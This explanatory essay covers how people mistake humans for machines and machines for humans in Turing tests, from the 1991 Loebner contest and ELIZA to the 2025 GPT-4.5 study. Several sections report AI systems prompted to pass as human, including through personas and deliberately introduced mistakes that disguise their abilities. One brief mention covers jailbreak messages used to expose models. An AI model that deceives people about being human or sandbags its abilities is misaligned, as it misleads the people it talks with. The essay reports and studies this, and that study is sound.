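# When human experts are taken for machines and machines are taken for humans

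## What it means to mistake a person for a machine, or a machine for a person

Attribution is the judgment that a piece of work, or one side of a conversation, comes from a person or from a machine. Teachers make this judgment about essays, editors about manuscripts, and researchers about online survey answers. The best-known example is the Turing test, a text conversation in which a judge has to tell a hidden person from a hidden program. An evaluator is any person or program that judges who made something or how good it is.

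An evaluator usually sees only the text, and so has to reason from what people and machines can normally do, which can lead to mistakes. *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (Shieber, 1994) describes a public contest in 1991 where three judges took a woman who knew a great deal about Shakespeare for a computer, at least one of them because they thought no human would know that much. Experimenters can now easily produce the opposite mistake, where people take a program for a person.

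### Four outcomes

An evaluator can make two kinds of error. A false positive is mistaking a human for a machine, or human work for a machine's, and a false negative is the reverse. Some researchers swap the terms. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* treats "human" as the thing to detect, so its false alarms are AI-generated voices that listeners take for human.

Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, supply a full set of real numbers. They had 786 people work in groups of three by text chat, placed AI agents in many of the groups without saying so, and afterwards asked each participant whether each teammate was a human or an AI. Of 1,572 answers, 257 were "not sure". The other 1,315 fall out like this:

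| | Verdict: human | Verdict: machine |
|---|---|---|
| **Teammate was human** | 495 (correct) | 245 (false positive) |
| **Teammate was a machine** | 358 (false negative) | 217 (correct) |

The participants who gave a definite verdict were right 54% of the time. They mistook 62% of the machines for people and 33% of the people for machines, a difference that the overall accuracy does not reveal.

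Evaluators can have the same overall accuracy but make different mistakes. Suppose they judge ten people and ten machines. One who tosses a coin gets about five of each right and scores about 50%. Another calls everyone human and also scores 50%, getting all the people right and all the machines wrong. A third calls everyone a machine and scores 50% too, but wrongs all ten people. The second and third evaluators show response bias, a tendency to favour one verdict whatever the evidence.

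Psychologists separate this leaning from the ability to tell the two apart with a pair of formulas from signal detection theory. Let H be the share of human items that an evaluator calls human, and F the share of machine items that the same evaluator calls human. The function z turns a share into a position on a bell curve, with z(50%) = 0 and larger shares giving positive values. Then

sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F)

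criterion c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

A d′ of zero means that the evaluator cannot tell people from machines at all. A negative c means a bias towards answering "human", and a positive c means a bias towards "machine". The coin-tosser scores zero on both. Someone who answers "human" for nine items in ten, regardless of who or what made them, also has a d′ of zero but a c of about −1.28.

Programs that act as evaluators can be much more biased toward one answer than people are. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave 19 AI models a set of real and AI-made face portraits. One model, claude-opus-4.8, caught 96% of the AI portraits but accepted only 32% of the real photographs as real. Another, llama-4-maverick, accepted 98.5% of the real photographs but caught only about 18% of the fakes. Their overall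 scores were similarly mediocre (64% and 58%), although they erred in opposite directions. The adults whom the researchers had tested earlier were about equally accurate on both kinds of picture (85.7% and 84.7%). Even a model that caught all 132 AI portraits, claude-fable-5, called 22.7% of the real photographs fake. How much harm such a bias does in practice depends on the base rate, the share of items that are machine-made, which matters a great deal for detection software.

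### Two beliefs behind one verdict

Bayes' rule is the standard way to get from evidence to a verdict. Alan Turing, the mathematician the test is named after, wrote out a convenient form of it that he called the factor principle. It appears in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography* (2015), a codebreaking paper from the Second World War that became public only long after his death. In his example, which uses figures he admitted were probably wrong, one man in five dies of heart failure, two-thirds of those men die in bed, and a quarter of other men do. Before we know where a man died, the odds that he died of heart failure are 1 to 4. Dying in bed is 2/3 ÷ 1/4, or 8/3, times as likely with heart failure as without it. If we learn that he died in bed, we multiply the odds by 8/3 to get 2 to 3, a probability of 40%.

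For authorship the rule reads:

odds of human after the evidence = odds of human before × P(evidence given human) / P(evidence given machine)

The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio, and it contains two beliefs, one about people and one about machines.

Suppose a judge starts with even odds that a hidden partner is human, and the partner gives an expert answer to a hard question. If the judge believes that 1% of people and 20% of machines could give that answer, the likelihood ratio is 0.01/0.20, or 0.05. The odds that the partner is human become 1 to 20, a probability of about 5%. If the judge instead believes that only 0.1% of machines could give that answer, the ratio is 10 and the probability is about 91%. The judge's conclusion changes only because of the different belief about machines, since the answer and the judge's belief about people are the same in both cases.

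Changing the judge's belief about people can also change the estimate. If the judge hears that the organisers recruited specialists, half of whom could answer the question, and the figure for machines is still 20%, the ratio is 2.5 and the chance that the respondent is human is 71%.

A false positive can occur even when the judge's beliefs are accurate. If the 1% and 20% figures were true, a judge who said "machine" on hearing an expert answer would be right 20 times in 21. The other time, the partner would be a human expert. A sensible rule can therefore still misclassify unusual people most often.

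Turing's paper also contains two warnings that apply to judging authorship. He multiplies the factors from several pieces of evidence only on the assumption that they are independent. A judge who notices that a reply is quick, fluent and free of typing errors may count three signs of a machine. If each is twice as likely from a machine, multiplying them gives odds of 8 to 1, but only 2 to 1 is justified if they always occur together. Turing also warned that there may be "other theories not yet suggested". For example, a person may have looked the answer up or edited a machine's draft.

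Few evaluators do this sum, but their choices still reveal which clues they count and in which direction. *Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) measured this. Each of 3,824 people read a short story and two correct answers to a question about it, one from a person and one from an OpenAI model, and picked out either the human's answer or the AI's. GPT-4's answers were longer than people's, and judges who treated length as a sign of a machine did fairly well. GPT-5's answers were no longer than people's, but judges still gave weight to length. Their d′ fell from 1.36 with GPT-4 to 0.77 with GPT-5 when they were looking for the AI's answer, and from 1.10 to 0.27 when they were looking for the human's.

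Part of the fall is due to GPT-5 writing more like a person, rather than to people's beliefs. But a simple statistical model that used features such as punctuation and typing errors could still tell GPT-5's answers from people's with 92.5% accuracy, and GPT-5 reached a d′ of about 2 as the judge. Zhao and colleagues suggest that many people were applying a rule that fitted an older machine. Consistent with this, frequent chatbot users had dropped the old rule about length when the task was to find the AI's answer. The researchers did not assign anyone to use chatbots, however, so chatbot use may not be the cause.

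### Turing's game

Turing described his test in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) to replace the question "Can machines think?", which he considered too meaningless to discuss. In the original game, a man and a woman sit out of sight, and an interrogator puts written questions to both to find out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then asks whether the interrogator will go wrong as often when a machine takes the man's part. Later in the paper, a man takes the woman's part, which is closer to the test as people now run it, with a judge trying to tell a human from a machine. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning.

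Turing also raises the objection that his game is weighted against the machine. A man pretending to be a machine would be given away at once by his slow and inaccurate arithmetic, and an interrogator could likewise set the machine sums and recognise it by its "deadly accuracy". Turing replies that a program built for the game would not try to give right answers, but would "deliberately introduce mistakes". To pass, the machine has to hide both its speed and its accuracy. In one of the paper's sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764 and, after about 30 seconds, receives the answer 105,621. The correct sum is 105,721, but Turing does not comment on the error.

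Nearly every computer and hardly any person can produce an instant, correct sum, so by Bayes' rule such an answer counts heavily towards "machine". A program therefore does better in the game by performing below its ability, while a person with a gift for mental arithmetic does worse by using it fully.

Turing thought that a man who has seen thousands of machines, all built for narrow purposes and none very varied in behaviour, concludes that machines in general must be like that. Turing compared this with English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that learning French is silly. The judges who kept counting words after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4 may have made the same kind of inference from more recent machines.

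### One hidden partner or two

Turing's 1950 game is a three-party test, in which the interrogator questions a person and a machine side by side. In the two-party form, the interrogator questions one hidden partner, who may be either. Turing knew this form as well. He likened the game with one player left out to a viva voce, the oral examination that shows whether a student understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025) reports that in 1952 he proposed a version with a jury and a single contestant. Many later experimenters chose the two-party form because, according to *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), it is easier to run and the result does not depend on how human the third player seems.

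The choice between a two-party and a three-party test changes what the errors mean. A two-party judge can call every partner human, so the format does not limit response bias. A three-party judge must label one partner human and the other a machine, so every wrong answer is both a false positive and a false negative, because the machine is judged human and the person is judged a machine. The three-party judge can also compare a live sample of each, while the two-party judge must rely on prior ideas of how people and machines talk.

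Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, ran the same small model, Llama 3.2 1B, in two-party and three-party tests. Judges recognised it as a machine in 28 of 41 two-party conversations (68.3%) and 27 of 29 three-party ones (93.1%). The researchers then added a persona prompt, which instructed the model to speak as someone who makes typing errors, hesitates and uses slang. Recognition dropped to 18 of 41 (43.9%) in the two-party test and 22 of 31 (71.0%) in the three-party test.

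I would not put the whole gap down to the second chat window.

The three-party judges also had five minutes, while the two-party judges had two. They had to pass a short quiz on the instructions and earned a bonus for a right answer. Every partner in the two-party version was a machine, so the 43.9% figure measures only false negatives, and a judge who called everyone a machine would have scored 100%.

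### Who made it, how good it is, and whether to trust it

Evaluators tend to infer a text's authorship, quality or trustworthiness from one of the others, although the three are separate matters. For example, a poem can be good even if a machine wrote it, and having a human author doesn't make a sentence true.

Judgments of quality and authorship are most visibly linked in art. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analyses an online test in which thousands of people judged 50 pictures, 26 of them AI-made, and then named a favourite. People called their own favourite human 76.6% of the time, while others called the same pictures human 54.6% of the time. Yet 55.6% of the favourites were AI-made, so liking a picture was no guide to its authorship. In a poetry experiment that the paper reanalyses, readers rated AI poems higher on average than poems by human poets (5.30 against 4.18 out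 of 7), and each extra rating point was associated with an 11.5-percentage-point rise in the chance of a "human" verdict. Readers called 61% of the AI poems human, compared with 55% of the human poems. Neither data set shows whether people liked the work because they thought it human or thought it human because they liked it.

People took excellence as a sign of a human here, although they had taken the Shakespeare expert's excellence as a sign of a computer. Both inferences make sense to someone who believes that machines are good at facts and bad at art. Even within the picture test, people disagreed about what technical skill suggested, with 477 respondents saying they mainly treated technically impressive art as AI-made and 182 saying they did the reverse.

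Readers' guesses about whether an AI wrote a text can also affect how much they trust it. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026), 64% of participants agreed that they had judged a post's trustworthiness or transparency partly by whether it sounded like AI. Those participants rated the AI-altered posts somewhat lower, though the correlation was weak (r = −0.18 for trustworthiness). In *Beyond "Made with AI"*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe a "Fluency Trap" in which readers believe fluent falsehoods and discount accurate text that is labelled as AI-written. Such a label identifies the author but doesn't show what supports the claims. The researchers also tested an idealised version of a tool that displays how many of a text's claims have verified support. Participants who saw this information separated true from fabricated texts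 by a wide margin, while those who saw no such signal showed no detectable ability to do so.

The group-chat experiment of Yan and colleagues suggests that an AI agent's manner also affects trust. Participants trusted human teammates slightly more than AI ones, 5.47 against 5.22 on a seven-point scale. The gap between supportive and contrarian AI agents was almost three times as large, 5.57 against 4.87.

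## The Shakespeare expert judged to be a computer in 1991, and later contests

The Shakespeare expert was Cynthia Clay, a writer, and the contest took place at Boston's Computer Museum on 8 November 1991. Hugh Loebner, a manufacturer of theatre equipment, had offered $100,000 for the first program to pass a full Turing test, and the best entry that day would receive $1,500. The psychologist Robert Epstein organised the event with a committee that spent almost two years on the rules. Shieber, a Harvard computer scientist who served as a referee, left thinking the contest had no clear purpose and wrote a hostile but careful account of it.

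The ten judges were members of the public who had answered a newspaper advertisement that asked for little beyond typing ability. The committee screened out anyone with special expertise in computer science. It thought no program of the day could pass as human in an open conversation, so it gave each terminal a single topic and told the judges to keep to it and chat naturally, without "trickery or guile". The committee and referees tried to define this by asking what one might say to a stranger on an aeroplane. A judge could ask whether Washington has any zoos, but not whether it is bigger than a breadbasket. Daniel Dennett, the philosopher who chaired the committee, had argued in print that such restrictions lead people to overestimate programs.

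Six programs were to compete against four confederates, the hidden humans with whom judges compare the programs, but the rented computers failed. After almost two hours of repairs, the committee went ahead with two confederates: Clay, who discussed Shakespeare, and Lisette Gozo, who discussed women's clothing. It also cut each conversation from about fifteen minutes to about seven so that reporters could meet their deadlines.

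Each judge ranked the eight terminals from least to most human and then drew a line across the ranking, with supposed computers on one side and supposed people on the other. The ranks decided the prize. The line had no effect on it, but it preserved every judge's verdict on every terminal. By Shieber's count they came out like this:

| Topic | Behind the terminal | Judges who said "human" | Judges who said "computer" |
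|---|---|---|---|
| Women's clothing | Lisette Gozo | 10 | 0 |
| Shakespeare | Cynthia Clay | 7 | 3 |
| Whimsical conversation | Joseph Weintraub's program | 5 | 5 |
| Dissatisfactions in relationships | Kenneth Colby's program | 2 | 8 |
| Second-grade school topics | a simulated seven-year-old | 1 | 9 |
| Burgundy wines, dry martinis, small talk | three other programs | 0 of 30 | 30 of 30 |

The judges got eight of their 60 decisions about programs wrong (13%) and three of their 20 decisions about people wrong (15%), so as a group they leaned towards neither answer. But all three mistakes about people were about Clay, and five of the eight about programs were about Weintraub's. In the averaged rankings, both women finished above all six programs. The audience, who watched the conversations on large screens and could compare notes, also rarely made mistakes. Of the 77 people who handed in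 forms, five took Clay for a computer.

Accounts of the contest disagree on how many judges mistook a confederate for a computer and on who was rated the most human. In a 1992 message that Shieber quotes, Epstein wrote that two judges had made the mistake, although he later said three. Seibel's *Turing Test, Etc* (1992) also gives two. Seibel, who had bought the 169 pages of transcripts from the museum and interviewed Clay, reports that she was rated "the most human" of all, whereas Shieber reports that Gozo was. Each woman received only ten verdicts, so a single disputed verdict changes the error rate by ten percentage points.

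### Why knowledge counted against Clay

Clay had answered the same advertisement as the judges. According to Seibel, the interviewers found that she knew a great deal about Shakespeare and decided that she might be a perfect confederate. Nearly every judge asked for her favourite play, and she named a different one each time to amuse herself. She warned them that it is bad luck to say *Macbeth*, and remarked that the s sounds in Lady Macbeth's speeches make her seem "snaky". One judge asked why people had called the politician Mario Cuomo "Hamlet on the Hudson". She answered "His brooding" and went back to Shakespeare, while the referees behind her worried about whether the question was still on topic.

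No program in the room could do anything like this. The dry-martini program, for example, could not give the ingredients of gin. Yet Shieber records that at least one judge decided Clay was a computer because "[no] human would have that amount of knowledge about Shakespeare".

In terms of Bayes' rule, the judge who took Clay for a computer underestimated how likely a human contestant was to talk as she did and overestimated how likely a program was to do so. Very few people picked at random could have talked that way, but the committee had picked Clay for her knowledge, which the judges did not know. The judge must also have thought that a 1991 program could discuss Shakespeare in depth. For a related reason, the committee had kept expert topics such as moon rocks out of the contest, because it thought judges would too easily recognise a specialist program as a computer.

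The interviews used to select the judges may have led them to expect more of programs. Each applicant chatted on an unconnected laptop with ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s that imitates a psychotherapist. Seibel reports that more than half of them said they had been talking to a human. Several judges later told the organisers that ELIZA had raised their hopes and that the contest programs had disappointed them. The order of the conversations may also have mattered. Rose-Ann San Martino, a judge whom Seibel interviewed, met Clay first and could not tell whether Clay was a human or a computer, because she did not yet know how well a computer would talk. She found the job easier after a few minutes with the simulated seven-year-old, which kept repeating itself.

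Besides showing unusual knowledge, Clay quoted long passages word for word, and her replies appeared on the judges' screens in bursts, as a computer's output might. Nobody can now separate the effects of these on the verdicts. The rate at which such judges would misjudge Clay is also uncertain, because three wrong verdicts in ten give a usual 95% interval of about 11% to 60%. Clay was only one expert, so the result may not hold for experts in general.

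### ELIZA, PARRY and the whimsical talker

Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT wrote ELIZA in the mid-1960s. The program looks for a trigger word in what the user types and returns a stock reply, or turns the user's own sentence around. Given "I am worried about my brother", it might produce "Why are you worried about your brother?" ELIZA imitates therapists who follow Carl Rogers by asking bland questions and encouraging the patient to go on. Humphrys, who wrote his own version as a student in 1987, points out that such a therapist never has to engage with the details of the patient's problems.

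Weizenbaum was taken aback by how much people read into ELIZA. His secretary, who knew it was a program, once asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. The tendency to credit a simple program with human understanding is now called the ELIZA effect. People who don't know they are talking to a program can even mistake it for a person. *A Turing Test Passed* (2024), a typescript in the Computer History Museum's online archive, recounts a story told by Daniel Bobrow of Bolt Beranek and Newman, a firm in Cambridge, Massachusetts. One Saturday morning, a vice-president of the firm came into the computer room, found a note on the teletype with instructions for typing messages, and mistook a version of ELIZA for Bobrow. In the retelling that Seibel heard, the vice-president threatened to fire Bobrow.

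Half the judges called Weintraub's winning entry in 1991 human, although it worked in much the same way. When a judge said she was ready for some fun, it replied with a question about why she needed to say that she was ready for some fun. When another judge said he couldn't understand the question and added a remark about the whimsy of poets, the program repeated almost the whole sentence back to him.

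Shieber explains this by the choice of topic. "Whimsical conversation" is a style of talking rather than a subject, so the program's non sequiturs fit the label on its terminal, and a judge could take a reply that happened to be apt as a sign of a mind. Shieber calls the trick "PARRY's finesse", after an earlier program by Kenneth Colby that imitated a paranoid patient. Colby and his colleagues had shown psychiatrists transcripts of conversations with PARRY and with real paranoid patients, and the psychiatrists did no better than chance at picking out the program. Paranoid patients often ignore questions or change the subject, so doing the same does little to expose a program. Weizenbaum jokingly replied that he had a model of infantile autism that never responded at all and could run on a typewriter with no computer attached.

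A program that poses as a joker makes its nonsense less suspicious. Suppose that 2% of ordinary people and 60% of programs would give a nonsensical reply in a short chat. The likelihood ratio is 0.02/0.60, or 1 to 30, so one such reply is strong evidence of a program. If the judge believes that the partner is a joker, and that half of all jokers would talk nonsense, the ratio rises to 0.50/0.60, and the same reply is only weak evidence. Clay had the opposite problem, since the judges saw nothing on her terminal that would lead them to expect a specialist.

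The 1991 verdicts fit this explanation fairly well. The programs that played a whimsical talker and a seven-year-old received six of the eight "human" verdicts, while the programs on wine and martinis, topics on which a judge could expect straight answers, received none. Colby's entry, on relationships, received the other two and fits the explanation less well. Weintraub's program also imitated the rhythm and slips of human typing better than its rivals, which must have helped.

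The rules also made Weintraub's program harder to expose. At the press conference, Shieber asked Weintraub how he would expose it himself. Weintraub said he would type gibberish and see whether the program repeated it later, but the rules banned this as trickery. They also banned his next idea, asking the same question several times. Weintraub won again in 1992, with the topic "men vs. women".

### Did the rules force some of the errors?

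Shieber also complained about the dividing line between humans and computers. The organisers had told the judges that at least two terminals were human, so each judge was supposed to put at least two on the human side. After equipment failures reduced the confederates to two, Clay and Gozo were the only correct choices. A judge who put Clay among the computers therefore had to count a program as human to reach two. A judge could, however, call a program human and still place both women correctly. Shieber thought the requirement might account for one or two of the errors.

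Epstein replied that two of the ten judges had drawn the line after a single entry despite the instruction, and that three of the five who called Weintraub's program human had ranked it above one or both of the women. He counted only two cases in which the instruction could have forced a judge to call a program human. Shieber did not find it reassuring that judges had ignored the rules. He attributed the high rankings to PARRY's finesse, and said that two such cases were exactly what he had been claiming.

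So the two men agreed on the arithmetic. Without those two errors, the judges still took programs for people six times in 60. The false positives remain, since the instructions did not require anyone to call Clay a computer.

### The confederate effect

Researchers call it the confederate effect when judges in a Turing test take the hidden human for a machine, as they did with Clay. Warwick and Shah (2016), in *The Importance of a Human Viewpoint on Computer Natural Language Capabilities*, trace the term to a 2005 paper by Shah and Henry. The effect also appeared at the 2003 Loebner contest, held at the University of Surrey, where judges scored each partner on a scale on which 1.00 meant "definitely a machine". Two judges gave that score to the female confederate and two gave it to the male one. One judge gave it to both.

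At the 2006 contest, two judges, both native English speakers, each questioned Jabberwacky, the program that won that year's bronze medal, and a hidden human who was not a native speaker. Researchers who later analysed the conversations argued that Turing had overlooked emotion, and that a person who expresses none in text can look like a machine. Emotion may be harder to convey in a second language.

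When a judge compares one person with one program, a "machine" verdict on the person may mean only that the program seemed more human. Huma Shah, who designed the 2008 contest at the University of Reading, found a way to distinguish this from a judge believing the person was a machine. As she explains in Cambridge Blog's *The Turing test is more than mere theatre* (2016), she included control pairs of two humans or two machines, which nobody had done before.

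Shah and Warwick's *Distinguishing AI from Male/Female Dialogue* reproduces several of the judges' conversations with the 24 pairs of humans. In one, a judge called an international student a machine, saying that he had "missed some questions". The student often returned questions instead of answering them. When asked for his favourite film, he typed the same question back. ELIZA does this constantly, so the judge had noticed a real sign of a program, but the student was perhaps being polite or struggling with his English. The woman on the other half of the screen was just as evasive, yet the judge decided that she was human, and thought she was a man. When he asked whether she had been there all day in a human or non-human capacity, she replied that it depended.

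No program was present to seem more human than the student, so the error must have come from his replies and the judge's expectations. But the judges did not know that some pairs were controls containing two people, and a judge who assumed that every pair included a program would have tried to identify one even when both were human.

Judges had only five minutes of typed conversation to go on, and in 12 of the 24 tests they also got the sex of at least one hidden person wrong. One judge took a privately educated teenage girl for a British man in his twenties. A professor who read her transcript years later, and who was not a native English speaker, thought she was not human.

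### Bletchley Park, 2012

On 23 June 2012, the 100th anniversary of Turing's birth, Kevin Warwick and Huma Shah held a day of tests at Bletchley Park, where Turing had worked as a codebreaker. According to their *Intelligent Agents*, there were 180 five-minute tests, with five programs, 30 judges and 25 hidden humans. Some judges questioned one partner, and others questioned a human and a program side by side. The side-by-side tests were harder for the programs, according to *Eugene Goostman has done it again!*, a 2014 blog post. The organisers asked the hidden humans to be themselves but not to give away who they were, an instruction that invites evasive answers, which look mechanical.

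Warwick took a turn as a hidden human. He asked one judge "how are you?", and when the judge replied "I'm good", he asked whether that was the judge's name, "like in the Good Life". *The Good Life* was a British television comedy about a couple named Tom and Barbara Good. The judge, who had apparently never heard of it, asked whether Tom and Barbara were Warwick's names and concluded that Warwick was definitely a machine. None of the six judges who questioned Warwick that day classified him as human.

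Another judge mistook a human for a machine after an odd test of knowledge. Warwick and Shah's *The Future of Human-Machine Communications* reproduces the conversation, which began with the single word "pastasciutta", Italian for a pasta dish. The judge then asked whether anything in the word was familiar. The hidden human replied that he or she could see no sexual aspect to it, apparently taking "familiar" in an old sense that the judge did not know, and then said the game was boring. The judge's verdict was "definitely a machine". Warwick and Shah point out that it is unclear why recognising an Italian word should mark anyone as a person or a program.

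The judge in a third conversation had better grounds for mistaking a human for a machine. The hidden human claimed to have no name, could not recall going to school or having a job, and denied ever having been to Bletchley Park, though the conversation was taking place there. Warwick and Shah think that this person may have understood the question to mean an earlier visit, and may have taken the request for anonymity too far. They find the judge's mistake defensible, which seems reasonable.

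The sort of remark that led judges to take these people for machines helped programs pass as human. One program claimed to be in a pub with Wi-Fi, borrowed a line from Monty Python about five-minute arguments, and mentioned a band called Dread the Fear. The judge had not heard of the band, asked what sort of music it played, and decided that the partner was definitely human. Warwick and Shah suggest that the program's apparent depth of knowledge was convincing. Warwick's own unfamiliar reference, however, counted against him. The judge of another program was certain that it was a person after it said it could see only "RGB values", the numbers computers use to store colours, and told a joke about a robot visiting the doctor.

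In *What It's Like to Judge the Turing Test*, Falk recalls asking a partner at Bletchley whether the *Star Wars* prequels were bad. The partner replied that their director, George Lucas, "should be shot", and Falk decided the partner was human, reasoning that only a real film fan could be so angry. Researchers had drawn the same rule about emotion from the 2006 contest, but a programmer could satisfy it with one stored sentence.

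The explanations for the other verdicts are mostly guesses the organisers made after they knew which participants were human. When a teenage judge took an adult man for a machine during a chat about music, the organisers blamed a generation gap. They may be right, but the same transcript would support other explanations. In *Human misidentification in Turing tests*, Warwick and Shah also chose transcripts in which judges had taken a human for a machine, which can show that a fluent native speaker, or the organiser himself, may fail to pass as human. Their collection cannot give an error rate or show that references to old television programmes cause more errors than other remarks, because it leaves out the conversations in which judges met such a reference and answered correctly.

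### Eugene Goostman

The most famous of these programs was Eugene Goostman, which was presented as a 13-year-old boy from Odessa, Ukraine. On 6 and 7 June 2014, Warwick and Shah ran 150 side-by-side tests at the Royal Society in London, with 30 judges and five programs. Each judge tested each program once, for five minutes, and could answer "human", "machine" or "unsure". The judge failed to identify Goostman as a machine in 10 of its 30 tests (33%). In *Can machines think?* (2015), Warwick and Shah declared it the first program to pass the Turing test on unrestricted conversation.

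Goostman's persona excuses the program's mistakes, as PARRY's did. A boy writing in a foreign language can miss the point, make grammatical mistakes and be rude without seeming any less human. One judge, an actress and writer, corrected Goostman's English, told it off for its manners, and classified it as a human who was not a native speaker. The program also dodged questions by asking its own. The sentence "And I forgot to ask you where you are from" appears repeatedly in its conversations from both 2012 and 2014. Anyone who reads the transcripts together can see that it is a stock line, but a judge who talked to Goostman only once could not have noticed the repetition.

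Epstein, who organised the 1991 contest, wrote to *The Guardian* within days. His research institute, AIBRT, lists the letter as "Claims that the Turing test has been passed are nonsense". There is good reason to share his doubts. Warwick and Shah took their pass mark from Turing's 70% figure for the average interrogator, but Turing offered that figure as a forecast, and it is a stretch to read it as the definition of a pass. In 1952 he set a vaguer and probably harder standard, that the machine should fool a "considerable portion" of a jury.

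Even by Warwick and Shah's own count, Goostman passed by the smallest possible margin. Their 2015 report sets the threshold at more than 30% wrong identifications, which with 30 judges means at least ten. Goostman got exactly ten, and at least one of those was an "unsure" from a judge who was equally unsure about the human on the other half of the screen. If only "human" verdicts count, Goostman had at most nine, which is not more than 30%. Warwick and Shah also note that the figure rises to 45% if tests in which the judge misidentified the hidden human are included. But this credits the program with the confederate effect, so an awkward or secretive confederate would improve its score without any change in the program.

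Thirty conversations were too few to establish whether Goostman passed under any of these rules. Ten failures in 30 are compatible with a true failure rate of about 19% to 51%, so another 30 judges from the same public could easily have produced the opposite result.

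## GPT-4.5 chosen over real people in a 2025 Turing test

Eugene Goostman's pass in 2014 depended on a single verdict in 30 games. Eleven years later, Jones and Bergen, two cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, ran a much larger test on large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. They reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) that judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human far more often than they picked the real person it was competing with. The journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in May 2026 and added a longer test.

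The researchers recruited 126 psychology students and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as a judge and four as a confederate. The judge saw a split screen and chatted with the confederate on one side and a machine on the other. Messages could be at most 300 characters long, and the players had to take turns. After at most five minutes, the judge said which partner they thought was human, how confident they were and why. The machines replied after a delay that grew with the length of the messages. After exclusions, 1,023 games remained, with a median of eight messages per conversation.

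Jones and Bergen publicly registered their hypotheses before they collected the data. A machine would pass if judges did no better than guessing when they chose between it and a person. Inattentive judges also guess, so any program could pass with them. To check for this, the study included ELIZA, a program from the 1960s that attentive judges should catch. If the judges couldn't catch it, the other results would mean little.

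### One choice, two errors

The students and the Prolific participants took part in separate but almost identical experiments. The table gives the number of games in which the judge chose the machine as the human:

| Machine | Students | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 74 of 107 | 111 of 147 | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 49 of 108 | 90 of 139 | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, no persona | 14 of 53 | 33 of 70 | 38% |
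| GPT-4.5, no persona | 18 of 65 | 32 of 76 | 36% |
| ELIZA | 11 of 60 | 20 of 73 | 23% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 9 of 54 | 18 of 71 | 21% |

Judges in both groups could usually tell ELIZA from a person, so they were not guessing. Both groups chose GPT-4.5 with the persona over real people more often than chance can explain. For LLaMa, a model from Meta, this was true only among the Prolific participants.

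In a three-party test, a judge who takes the machine for a person also takes the person for a machine, so judges made both errors in each of the 185 games that GPT-4.5 won with its persona. Over all 1,023 games, judges took a person for a machine 479 times, or 47% of the time. The rate depended heavily on the machine, rising from 23% of games against ELIZA to 73% against GPT-4.5 with the persona, although the people came from the same pool.

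Unlike Huma Shah in 2008, Jones and Bergen did not include control pairs of two humans, so their figures don't show whether people judged to be machines seemed mechanical or only less human than the machine they were paired with. Their earlier two-party test, reported in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, gives a better idea of how people fare when judged alone. Judges called GPT-4 human 54% of the time and real people 67% of the time, so they mistook people for machines about a third of the time even without a machine to compare them with.

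The 73% also means that judges noticed a real difference between GPT-4.5 and the confederates but drew the wrong conclusion from it. If the two had been indistinguishable, judges would have been right about half the time. They were right 27% of the time, so reversing all their verdicts would have made them right 73% of the time.

Rahimov and colleagues argue that a machine should never outperform humans in a Turing test, and they take human accuracy below 50% as a sign that an experiment has gone wrong. They made the point about the two-party test, but it applies here too. Jones and Bergen reply that two real people would not always tie either, since judges may find one person's manner more human. A machine that beats most people has to fit the judges' idea of a human better than most people do. This is a good answer, but it means the score depends on what the judges think a human is like.

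### An introverted nineteen-year-old

In the prompt without a persona, Jones and Bergen told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human. They also gave it the rules, some recent news and, for the student experiment, details of the current psychology courses. The persona prompt added the character of a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who knows internet culture, uses slang and has limited knowledge of the world. Jones and Bergen chose this character, along with GPT-4.5 and LLaMa, after trying five prompts and seven models.

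The character roughly doubled GPT-4.5's success rate, from 36% to 73%. The model's abilities were the same in both conditions, so the gain came from how it presented itself. Bergen explains in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models won by making mistakes as a human would, and that their knowledge mattered little. Turing had similarly expected that a machine would need to hide its skill at arithmetic to pass as human.

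The persona's resemblance to the actual confederates can't be the main reason it worked. In the student experiment, the confederates were real students with an average age of about 21, so the persona did resemble them, and judges preferred the imitation in 69% of games. But the teenage character did even better, at 76%, among the Prolific participants, who were 39 on average.

In Jones and Bergen's explanation, each judge compares the two partners with an internal model of how humans behave and another of how AI behaves. A machine can win by matching the model of humans or by departing from the model of AI. ELIZA's victories are examples of the latter. Some judges picked it because it seemed sarcastic, and one wrote "I don't think AI would be so rude". Anyone who has met only polite assistants will take rudeness as good evidence of a person. ELIZA benefits from this by accident, since it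 is much older than those assistants.

The human confederates received no such coaching. Jones and Bergen suggest that the confederates might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old who liked slang, but the study did not test this.

### What worked for the judges

Judges made small talk about daily life or personal details in 61% of games, and in 50% they asked about things such as opinions, emotions and humour. (A game could fall into more than one category.) Only 12% of games included questions that tested knowledge or reasoning, the kind Turing had in mind.

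Judges did worst when they asked about the weather or human experiences. Jones and Bergen point out that models learn from many descriptions of being in love or feeling the wind on one's face, so such answers may be easy to imitate. Judges were most often right when they said something strange, such as a nonsense word or a random string of letters, or tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to make a model abandon its instructions. In 1991, Joseph Weintraub had suggested using gibberish to expose his own program. But few judges in 2025 used these methods, and those who did may have been better judges anyway.

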